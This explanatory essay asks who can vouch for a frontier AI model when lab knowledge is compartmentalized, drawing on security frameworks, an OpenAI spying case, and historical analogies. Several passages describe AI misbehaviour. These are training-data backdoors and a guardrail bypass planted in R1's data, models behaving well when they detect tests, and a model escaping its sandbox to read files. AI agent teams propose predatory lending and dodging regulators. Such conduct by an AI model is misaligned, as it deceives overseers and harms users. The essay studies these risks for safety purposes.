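# Can anyone vouch for a frontier AI model that was built in compartments?

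## What is divided up, and what vouching for a model means

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Most are large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it and are then trained further to act as assistants. A few companies, known as labs, build these models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. What a lab has learned about making its models is valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and much of it is compact enough for one employee to remember and take elsewhere. Labs have therefore begun to limit which employees may know what. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal limits on information, which had allegedly made work across teams slower and harder.

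The division is still partial. Buck, a researcher outside the labs, guesses in *How useful is the information you get* that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between someone like him and the company's chief executive. But the trend toward more division matters for anyone who has to answer for the finished product. Before a release, somebody must be able to state what the model is and why it is fit to use, and that person may have seen only part of how it was built.

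### How a frontier model comes about

Building a model starts with collecting data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes and evaluates Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists public web pages gathered by a crawler, public and private datasets, and synthetic text generated by other models. Staff then remove duplicates and use classifiers (small models that sort text into categories) to filter the rest. A data team usually handles this step. The filtering rules are sensitive for security as well as commercial reasons. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how attackers could work out a lab's filters and then post poisoned text online that would pass through them.

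Pretraining comes next. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it outputs, start random. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word or word fragment with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times across thousands of chips. A pretraining team holds the recipe (the model's architecture, the settings, and the mix of data), while infrastructure engineers keep the chips running.

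The result can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training changes that with example conversations, human judgements of which answer is better, and practice on tasks that a program can score. Post-training and alignment teams typically run this stage, and Anthropic also engages crowd workers through outside platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The teams save snapshots as they go and make variants, such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so a lab ends up with many files that someone could loosely call "the model".

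Three more layers go around the weights before the public sees anything:

- Safety filters, usually the work of a safeguards team, are separate classifiers that watch for dangerous requests and block or divert them.
- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the user's first message. Product teams often write it, with advice from safety staff.
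- Serving software loads the weights onto chips, passes requests to them and applies the filters. An inference team maintains it, and may compress the weights to make the model cheaper to run.

Labs publish little about exactly how they divide work between teams, and team names and boundaries differ from company to company. Some staff work across the stages. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every frontier lab now has a team working to figure out what its own AI is doing. One example is Anthropic's Interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of language models.

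The outer layers deserve as much attention as the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, which are stricter in the version for general use. Anthropic did some of the safety work on their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, outside the weights. Its *System Card* (2026) for that pair, from June, reports that the model had become worse at responding to users talking about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its chat site, and left the fix in training to future releases. When Fable 5's filters detected a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Within two days of first publishing the card, Anthropic had changed how another of the filters behaved.

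So vouching for a model means vouching for the integrated artifact, which is the exact combination of weights, system prompt, safety filters and serving software that a lab releases. Evidence about one layer applies only partly to the whole. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5, which it had tested, because the underlying model is the same. That reasoning is sensible for tendencies that come from the weights, but it is a weaker guide to what users will encounter, since the September card reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests.

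### Four ways to limit one person

Compartmentalization means dividing information, people and systems so that each person has access only to the part their work needs. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as grouping information to control access more finely than ranks of secrecy alone, so someone with the highest clearance can still lack access to a particular compartment. For AI labs, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, suggests possible boundaries between new architecture designs and methods of processing training data, or between research prototypes and production systems. It grades such measures by security level, from informal habits to separate buildings. One stated purpose of the measures is to reduce the number of people who have complete knowledge of a lab's most sensitive techniques.

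Split knowledge is a narrower arrangement in which several people each hold part of a secret and none holds all of it. The standard case is a cryptographic key. If a lab cuts a 128-bit key down the middle, each holder knows 64 bits and has 2^64 possibilities left to try instead of 2^128. A proper split starts with a random string A as long as the key K, and computes B = K ⊕ A, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. One person gets A and the other gets B. Either string alone is indistinguishable from noise, but A ⊕ B restores K. NIST's *split knowledge* entry generalizes this to n shares, any k of which rebuild the key, while k − 1 shares reveal nothing except perhaps its length. The payment-card industry's security standard, in the copy that Securitm hosts, expressly rules out simply cutting a key in two.

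A secret key can be split into shares that reveal nothing individually but recover the key when combined with XOR (⊕). Knowledge about a model doesn't divide this way. The data team's part is intelligible, and worth stealing, without the rest, and no similar operation turns what six teams know into an understanding of the whole model.

Dual control requires two authorised people for an action. It limits what one person can do but does not, by itself, limit what one person can know. Official definitions differ on how much the second person must contribute. A NIST control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* requires only that two authorised individuals approve an action, and gives "two-person control" as another name for dual authorization. NIST's *two-person control* entry also requires each person to be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. A colleague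 who approves a file they cannot interpret meets the weaker definition but not the stronger one, a difference that is likely to matter a good deal in a compartmentalized lab.

Separation of duties assigns the steps of a sensitive process (making, approving, recording, checking) to different people. NIST's *Separation of Duty (SOD)* entry gives the example of payroll, where the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. It also counts the two-person rule as a form of separation of duties, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *dual control* entry requires people who handle a key manually to divide knowledge of it. Real systems often combine these controls, which is partly why people confuse them.

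To see how they differ, suppose a lab stores its finished weights encrypted, and Ana and Ben both work on the release.

| Control | What it means for Ana and Ben | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalization | Ana knows how the team filtered the data; Ben knows the training recipe; neither can read the other's files | Ana may still be able to change anything in her own area unobserved |
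| Split knowledge | Each holds one share of the decryption key, and neither knows the key | Both may know everything about how the model came about |
| Dual control | The release command runs only if both approve | Both may know the key and the recipe |
| Separation of duties | Ana prepares the release, Ben approves it, and someone else keeps the log | Each may be able to read all the material |

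### Secrecy and freedom from tampering

Two aims of information security, confidentiality and integrity, are relevant throughout. NIST's *information security* entry, which takes its wording from US law, defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, and integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction. For AI, Banerjee and Aarne apply confidentiality to the weights, the training data and what users type and receive. They use integrity to mean that nobody has tampered with the weights, the data or the infrastructure for training and running the model.

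A lab can lose confidentiality without losing integrity, and vice versa. A thief who copies the weights leaves a model that works exactly as before, and a saboteur who alters them need not leak anything. Compartmentalization is primarily a tool for confidentiality. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cover theft and leakage, and discuss integrity only where it bears on them, while Banerjee and Aarne complain that government and industry give integrity too little attention. Neither definition settles whether a control chosen for secrecy also protects against tampering or makes tampering harder to notice.

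### Four claims a signatory might make

To vouch for a model is to state a specific claim about it, on stated evidence, and to answer for that claim if it turns out false. "This model is fine" is too vague to qualify. A person or body that signs for a release might mean any of four things:

1. These are the files we meant to release.
2. They came from these inputs by these steps.
3. Nobody inserted anything.
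4. The model behaves safely.

Claim one needs hashes and signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters whether the file holds one sentence or a trillion numbers. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature ties the hash to a signer, who holds a private key and publishes a matching public one. Software combines the private key with the hash to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the hash. The check shows that whoever controls the private key signed exactly this file, but not that they understood the file or that nobody stole the key.

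*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes attaching every statement about a model to such a fingerprint, so that nobody can substitute a different file under the same name. For an integrated artifact, the fingerprints have to cover every layer, because a hash of the weights alone could not distinguish Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1.

Claim two needs provenance, a record of what an artifact was made from, by which steps and by whom. Tan and colleagues want that record to identify the datasets and their versions, the training scripts, the software environment, settings such as the learning rate and random seeds, the type of chip, and the output files. Each entry would carry an attestation, a signed statement that a particular step produced a particular file from particular inputs. Different teams could in principle sign for different steps, though training attestations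 raise further difficulties. Some entries would appear only as hashes, so that a lab could commit to a setting without publishing it. An outsider could still discover a short entry, such as a learning rate, by hashing every plausible value and looking for a match, unless the lab added random characters before hashing. The proposal has no experimental results yet, and a valid signature does not guarantee that the entry is true.

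The third claim is a negative and much harder to support. One worry is backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only under a condition known to whoever planted them, such as a certain phrase in the input. Banerjee and Aarne also consider secret loyalties, where a model is disposed to advance a person's or group's interests even without a trigger. They think current models lack the abilities that sophisticated secret loyalties would require, but that this may change soon.

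Accurate files and records are compatible with either. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails. DeepSeek could still have honestly signed claims one and two about that model. Such attacks can also require very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Tan and colleagues also concede that integrity checks on files cannot rule out a backdoor.

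Support for claim three has to come from secure infrastructure with tamper-resistant logs, audits of the training data, and examination of the finished model's answers and weights. Banerjee and Aarne add a fourth approach, AI control, which means monitoring a model in use and blocking malicious actions. Control limits the damage if claim three is false, but it gives little reason to believe the claim is true. They judge all four approaches significantly underdeveloped. For now, a careful signatory could probably attest only that they had looked in specific places, using specific methods, and found nothing.

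Claim four concerns the model's behaviour, whatever its cause. The evidence for it comes from tests on the released combination, study of the model's internals, and monitoring after release. A safety case organises this evidence into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Claim four could fail even if the first three hold, because ordinary training can produce bad behaviour without a saboteur. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Good test results do not establish claim three, because a backdoored model will behave well for a tester who never finds the trigger.

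Claim four also comes in degrees. In the September card, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This is a usable form of vouching because Anthropic named a risk, a level and a reason, and specified which configuration each evaluation covered.

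Once a lab has divided its knowledge, who can truthfully make each of these claims, and on what evidence? One view is that labs should divide knowledge further, because otherwise a single insider or compromised account could give away everything. A second is that division leaves nobody in a position to notice a danger that shows only when someone puts the parts together. A third is that vouching never required one person who understands everything, and that many people who each answer for a part they can check may be enough.

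## The case for dividing knowledge inside a lab

The argument for dividing knowledge further starts with how little a thief would need to take. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the asset at risk an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. It might be a new architecture, a better way of cleaning training data, or a trick for serving a model cheaply. The definition excludes the weights, the raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

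Such insights are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months as methods improved. A rival who obtained a lab's methods could skip much of that work, and the benefit would outlast any single stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that uses people's judgements of answers to adjust a model. Someone who stole it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on. They would still have needed chips, data and engineers, although a thief without those could have sold the method to someone who had them.

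### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

A model's weights are a very large file. A lab can keep that file on a few servers, forbid copies on laptops and watch for unusually large transfers. Know-how is much harder to confine because it is spread across code, design documents, chat threads, slides and people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas are also very small. At a workshop that RAND held in May 2025, participants said that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture underlying modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a lab may not be able to secure a few obviously valuable insights and worry less about the rest.

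The study lists 44 ways of stealing insights. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier work on weights, and the six new ones mostly involve people seeing, hearing or remembering things, such as looking over a shoulder, planting a recorder, drawing someone out in friendly conversation or hiring a former employee. The 20 experts consulted were most concerned about spying through people. They also rated several routes, such as exposed passwords, as feasible even for an amateur with a $1,000 budget. In a 2016 experiment cited in the study, testers walked into 46 companies in eight countries and tried to collect sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half took less than 15 minutes.

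A calculation with invented numbers shows how division can limit the damage from leaks. Suppose 1,000 employees can read a recipe, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If only 50 people can read it, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. If the lab has 20 such recipes, each in its own compartment of 50 people, the chance of at least one leak is still 63%, but the expected loss is about one recipe, whereas a single leaker in an open lab could take all 20. The leaks would not be independent if one foreign service recruited people across several compartments. The main argument for compartments is that the service would still have to recruit someone in each compartment whose recipe it wanted.

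### What has happened at OpenAI

*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), a US Department of Justice press release, summarises the criminal complaint in the best-documented recent case. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, where meetings frequently covered confidential research, product plans and dealings with governments. Someone had hidden the recorder in toilet paper about two days earlier. Federal agents arrested an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025 and charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations.

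Prosecutors also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). All of this remains an allegation. By late November he was free on bond, and his lawyer was looking forward to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

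*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers concluded AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can reach. The case only partly supports that conclusion. The engineer was not authorized to enter the room or join its meetings, so a rule already limited who could hear those conversations, and the alleged recorder was a way around it. Executive meetings also bring together knowledge from different teams, so separating the engineers from one another would do little to protect what their managers discuss there. Rooms used for such meetings need physical protection as well.

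His alleged use of the company's own software is better evidence for division. According to a court filing, he used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find internal documents on executives' visits to Saudi Arabia (Reuters, republished by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about this kind of tool because an assistant that can search everything may give employees material they could not have opened directly. A lab that compartmentalizes its staff's access therefore has to restrict its AI tools in the same way.

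In the same investigation, five people familiar with OpenAI said the company stored most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Some staff had been raising security concerns with the company's leaders since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The size and complexity of the repository may once have discouraged a thief, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

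OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository holds neither the models' weights nor critical details about them. Both accounts could be true, since the company and its worried engineers may disagree about which details are critical. AsiaOne also reported that a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August, which suggests the company saw some serious problem.

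OpenAI had tried stricter division before. The tightening that SiliconANGLE reported in 2025 was known as "information tenting". During work on o1, the company's first reasoning model, staff had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. Tenting depends on people remembering to ask, and a lab can use it while still letting almost everyone read its repository. These cases all concern OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about how tightly Anthropic or Google DeepMind hold their own recipes.

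### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at level 4 also does everything in levels 1 to 3.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | How the lab divides knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | It doesn't; any employee who can log in can read any insight |
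| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive research only with people who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and monitored transfers |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state behind them | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
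| 5 | A thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a leading cyber power behind them | Staff confined to one top compartment, in separate buildings |

The study makes a weaker claim for its highest level of protection. A system at level 4 can "likely" thwart most operations of the corresponding kind, while one at level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The study describes what each level would require, but leaves each lab to decide which insights deserve that protection.

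### What Dr. Chen can no longer learn

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels by following one request through all of them. At an imaginary company, one team has developed a training recipe that reaches a given capability with much less computing power than competitors use. Dr. Chen, who works on the data team, has to decide which data to prioritise, so she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

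Without any controls, a colleague on another team pastes the whole recipe, its settings and the analysis behind it into a chat channel that dozens of people can see. A researcher in the channel saves it all on her laptop. She can learn everything, and so can anyone who takes over her laptop or the account of anyone in the channel. Level 1 adds encryption, logging and central storage, but she can still open the other team's repository and read the full recipe.

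At level 2 she can no longer open the repository. She asks her manager, who asks the recipe team's lead, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. She no longer learns which techniques the team used or how it configured them. The lead decides that she doesn't need to know, and only custom stops the lead from deciding otherwise.

Level 3 formalises the custom. The recipe team is now called ALPINE and the data team SUMMIT, codewords that reveal nothing about their work. A researcher cleared for ALPINE writes a sanitised summary, which reaches Dr. Chen through a logged channel. Monitoring software raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent SUMMIT anything before. Dr. Chen never sees an ALPINE document, so she can't check the summary against its source. An attacker who controls all of SUMMIT's systems can't see ALPINE's documents either, and an insider who asks one compartment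 after another for material leaves a conspicuous trail.

At level 4, two people in ALPINE have to approve the transfer. How well such rules restrain a dishonest insider is a separate question. Her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked. ALPINE and SUMMIT use different encryption keys, so even someone with full control of SUMMIT's servers couldn't read anything stored in ALPINE. When she writes a document that draws on the summary, the operating system tags that document too and limits where she can send it. She may therefore reach a sound conclusion about the data but be unable to show a colleague how she got there.

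By level 5, she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her question goes through administrators who are cleared to see the details of the request but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the answer in their own building, a security officer reviews it, and it goes on a storage device to a handover point under a two-person rule. She can't ask a quick follow-up question or chat informally with the people who ran the experiments. To move to ALPINE, she would need a formal review and might have to wait out a cooling-off period.

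Dr. Chen gets an answer at every level, and it may well be enough for her decision. She can choose data without knowing the secret techniques, and teams can likewise do without much of what they know about each other's work. That is a strong argument for level 2 and a fair one for level 3. However, the example favours division because she knows from the start exactly what to ask. A summary written to answer one question can omit something she would have recognised as important in the full recipe, and by level 5 she has little chance of discovering the omission.

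### The threat of tampering

An attacker might want to change the model rather than steal it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Ordinary performance tests tend to reveal sabotage, as well as a crude political slant, but they can miss backdoors.

Secret loyalties are the most worrying form of subversion, because a tester would have no single trigger to look for and the model might behave well whenever it detected signs of a test. Banerjee and Aarne found models lacking in awareness of their own situation, intelligence and the capacity to act independently. They list insiders as likely attackers, along with nation-states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents.

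The possible damage is large because so many people rely on a handful of models. In a hypothetical scenario set in 2028, a foreign intelligence service subverts a popular coding agent. The lab takes nine months to notice, and by then its customers can no longer tell which of their software is safe. The real cases cited are much simpler.

Dividing knowledge helps protect against tampering. Someone who can't find out how a lab screens its data will struggle to design something that gets past the screening. An account limited to one compartment can reach less of the model's supply chain. Several measures in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' framework, chosen mainly to prevent theft, would also make tampering harder to hide. At level 4, these measures include logs on media that nobody can overwrite, compulsory holidays during which someone else does the job and may notice irregularities, and reproducible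 builds for important software.

The two threats can also merge. Security staff at frontier labs told RAND they worry that poisoned training data could make a deployed model leak the lab's secrets. RAND cites Anthropic research in which standard safety training failed to remove a backdoor from a model.

Even so, the case for division is weaker against tampering than against theft. Limits on what people may read do not necessarily limit what they may change. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in September 2026, outside researchers reached OpenAI's shared repository through a compromised employee account, proposed one harmless change, and stopped without reading the code. Engineers inside a compartment usually need to be able to change the work there, and the tighter the compartment, the fewer colleagues can read those changes. To protect against tampering,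 a lab needs separate controls on changes, with reviewers who understand what they approve.

### What division costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the highest level conflicts with how AI research works. They write that confining people to one compartment is particularly hard because "researchers often need to integrate insights across multiple domains". They say a lab must therefore structure its work so that few people need more than one sensitive compartment, but they don't show how a lab could do this for a model whose data, training recipe and serving software all affect one another.

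The other burdens begin at level 3, where staff start to notice the constraints. Level 4 adds travel rules and searches on the way out of secure areas, and staff must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. Level 5 forbids remote work on insights and may require some staff to live on site. Labs have commercial reasons to resist these measures. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in a post quoted by AsiaOne.

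RAND's experts agreed that protecting insights requires sophisticated compartments, and largely agreed on levels 1 and 2. They split over the measures that would most harm productivity and culture. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be burdensome, but they disagreed about whether the protection would justify the burden in a particular organisation. They also disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, which some cybersecurity specialists doubted and most people with intelligence backgrounds considered essential against states.

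Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list one of the 20 participants under AI research and one under AI safety, while most of the others worked in security. The group was a sensible one to ask how thieves operate, but it was less well placed to judge what a safety team loses when it can't read the training recipe. Agreement among its members is weak evidence on that second question.

The framework from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also does not address who could vouch for the assembled model, and none of its measures gives anyone that job. The independent assessors at level 4 test whether someone can get around a compartment's boundaries, not whether the work inside is sound. The protected channel for whistleblowers, which begins at level 2, is for security concerns. At level 3, software brings sensitive components together for a particular job, then removes or locks the result, so the complete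 set may be in one place only while that job runs.

One measure at level 4 could complicate a signatory's job. To trace leaks, a lab plants slightly altered versions of its own training recipes and internal documents and watches for them to appear outside. This is a standard technique against spies, but it means that a person who reads a recipe can't assume the lab used it. Somebody would need a trustworthy record of which version was real, and access to that record would also be sensitive.

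The omission is understandable in a study of theft, and a lab could fairly easily add a role for vouching at the lower levels. At level 5, however, an integrator (a person or team cleared to see all compartments in order to judge the assembled model) would break the rule that nobody may have access to several of the most sensitive compartments at once. A lab that wanted both the rule and an integrator would have to make an exception, and the integrator would then be the most valuable person in the company for a spy to recruit.

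## The case that division leaves nobody able to see the danger

A lab that decides it can't risk having an integrator still has to judge whether its model is safe. Critics of division expect it to judge badly. They argue that safety staff can't audit work they aren't allowed to read, nobody will put together warning signs scattered across teams, and the few people who see everything will gain power that nobody can check.

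### Auditors outside the compartment

Buck's post *Ten people on the inside* describes a hypothetical AI company in a hurry, where only ten employees worry seriously about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend). They have about 3% of the company's computing power and very little influence. Whatever they introduce must require few resources and be easy to comply with, because the company will drop anything that makes other people's work harder.

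A commenter replied that even measures needing few resources might fail if the company stopped information from flowing between its parts, which the commenter had heard was already happening to some extent. The ten people could then no longer audit a risky project themselves. They would need to find someone on each team with a risky project and ask them to audit it.

Suppose the safety team notices that a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, and wants to know whether something in post-training caused this. With access to the training examples, they could search them, look at the results and search again. Without access, they have to describe the search to a colleague inside the compartment, who has other work to do and may have written the examples. The project's staff then largely inspect their own work, and the extra work falls on the people whom Buck's ten must avoid annoying.

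Another participant, drawing on experience at Google, answered that information flows poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless the company works to prevent this. If so, abolishing compartments would not give safety staff a full view. But a persistent auditor can get around mere disorganisation by asking questions, whereas a formal compartment makes asking a breach of the rules. Nobody in the discussion gave an example of an audit that failed for this reason, and judging by Buck's estimate of how much a technical employee can learn, the barriers still seem fairly low.

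### How NASA's reviewers approved a known fault

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through failed O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of its booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

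The sociologist Diane Vaughan first suspected that people at NASA had broken the rules, but, as she explains in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, the apparent violations turned out to be consistent with the agency's own rules. Nobody had hidden the fault either. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that everyone at the agency knew hot gas had been eroding the seals for years, but they misjudged how much it mattered.

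She calls the cause structural secrecy, meaning that "organization structure and information dependence obscured problem seriousness" from the people responsible for oversight. After a flight with erosion, the project's engineers and managers studied the damage, judged it acceptable and passed their evidence and conclusions upward. NASA's Flight Readiness Review then examined the case at four levels. The review was adversarial and open to all, but its members relied on the project groups for their data and analysis. Each approval became part of the basis for the next, so the review confirmed the groups' mistake instead of catching it.

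The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. Sometimes a flight with little or no damage followed one with damage, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. They dismissed very unusual damage as unlikely to happen again, and took frequent damage as a sign that the machine was working as predicted. NASA's internal safety office could not run its own tests to challenge these judgements, and it depended for money and authority on the organisation it was checking. An outside panel was more independent but inspected infrequently. Neither heard about a problem unless NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious.

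Someone who signs off on an AI model based on six teams' summaries would be in much the same position as those reviewers. If each team honestly reports that its oddities are within the normal range, that person has no independent way to find out that the range has shifted.

NASA had not restricted access to information about the seals, however, so Challenger isn't evidence that imposed secrecy causes disasters. The reviewers were free to ask for more information and still went wrong. This is evidence that opening the files wouldn't be enough, but it should worry a compartmentalised lab more, because its reviewers would also depend on summaries and would have no right to see the information they were based on.

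NASA also found it hard to fix the structure. The commission that investigated Challenger called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and local safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw. Seventeen years after Challenger, the agency lost the shuttle Columbia to another fault it had grown used to, foam that broke off during launch. The lesson for a lab is that reviewers need their own tests and budget as well as permission to read. The problem doesn't seem unique to NASA, since some reviewers of Boeing's 737 MAX did not understand how its new flight-control software behaved.

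### What the Oak Ridge staff did not know about water

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, is a closer parallel because its secrecy was deliberate. Physicists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, the kind of uranium that can sustain an explosion, from the much more common uranium-238. The Army wanted what the physicists knew to stay at Los Alamos. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and most other workers there didn't know what the plant was for. In the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2005)*, a chemist who worked at Oak Ridge recalls that people there called uranium only by a codename, "Tuballoy".

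The danger was a chain reaction. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. With enough material close together, the reaction keeps itself going and gives off deadly radiation. Water greatly reduces the amount needed because it slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. The physicist Richard Feynman, then a young group leader at Los Alamos, put the reduction at a factor of perhaps a hundred.

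Feynman gives the fullest account in *Los Alamos From Below*. Staff at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring uranium-235, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going to see what they were doing, and the Army eventually let him. In the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

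The Army had considered the risk. It knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified material in one place. Nobody involved in that decision had realised that water slows neutrons, which allows a much smaller amount of uranium to sustain a chain reaction.

Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Segrè to find every point where material would collect, while two groups calculated how much could safely come together. Feynman, whose group had worked on dry powder, then took the results to Oak Ridge. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed a room with many boxes of uranium but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so checking one room at a time would not have revealed the danger.

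Before the meeting, a lieutenant told Feynman that a colonel wanted him to tell the staff what to do but not how neutrons worked. Feynman objected that people could not follow such rules without understanding them. He added, in words Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

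Feynman explained the physics and the remedies, which were to space the boxes out and add cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers began redesigning the plants.

Feynman told this story long afterwards, and he is its hero. Other accounts support the outline. The Nuclear Museum records that he helped Oak Ridge's engineers work out how to store material without setting off a chain reaction, and the National Park Service also mentions his trip to help with safety. But the blame he places on secrecy and the colonel's five minutes at the window rest on his memory, though the codename fits his description of how little the workers knew.

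Feynman's account, if broadly right, is the best evidence that division leaves nobody able to see the danger. Recognizing the problem required both the physics known at Los Alamos and the floor plan at Oak Ridge. Segrè found it on a visit about something else. Nobody at Oak Ridge could have requested a summary of how water affects neutrons, because nobody there knew that it mattered.

### An experiment with divided AI agents

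Historical projects can't be rerun to compare divided work with undivided work, but Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with AI in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave the same 12 jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.1.

Ten of the jobs were consultancy projects, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. The agents in a team worked as managers, specialists and interns, and emailed one another until one of them wrote the final proposal. The other two were software projects. In one, the agents built a system to recommend news articles, using data in which false stories tended to attract more views. In the other, they built a system to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating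 a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. A manager agent divided the programming among coder agents, who approved one another's work.

A separate model graded the consultancy proposals for business value and for "ethics", meaning how well they followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. The researchers measured the software's results directly, by counting views and false stories, or costs and missed cases of sepsis. They scaled all scores from 0 to 1.

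On average, the teams did better at business and worse on ethics. In one scenario, a bank wanted more profit from consumer lending. Shen and colleagues report in a blog post on the work that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. It declined to target the most profitable borrowers because that would be predatory, and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. It proposed looking for customers in poor neighbourhoods, automatically offering to refinance their loans, and keeping regulators' attention to a minimum.

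Single agents refused jobs more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores. Excluding refusals reduced the gap across the consultancy jobs from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal also preferred the single agents' ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, tended not to. The narrow agents ignored emails from worried colleagues and then left those colleagues off later emails. In one run of the news project, a coder agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking system approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, without mentioning that the plan conflicted with its own system. Adding review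 alone did not close the gap.

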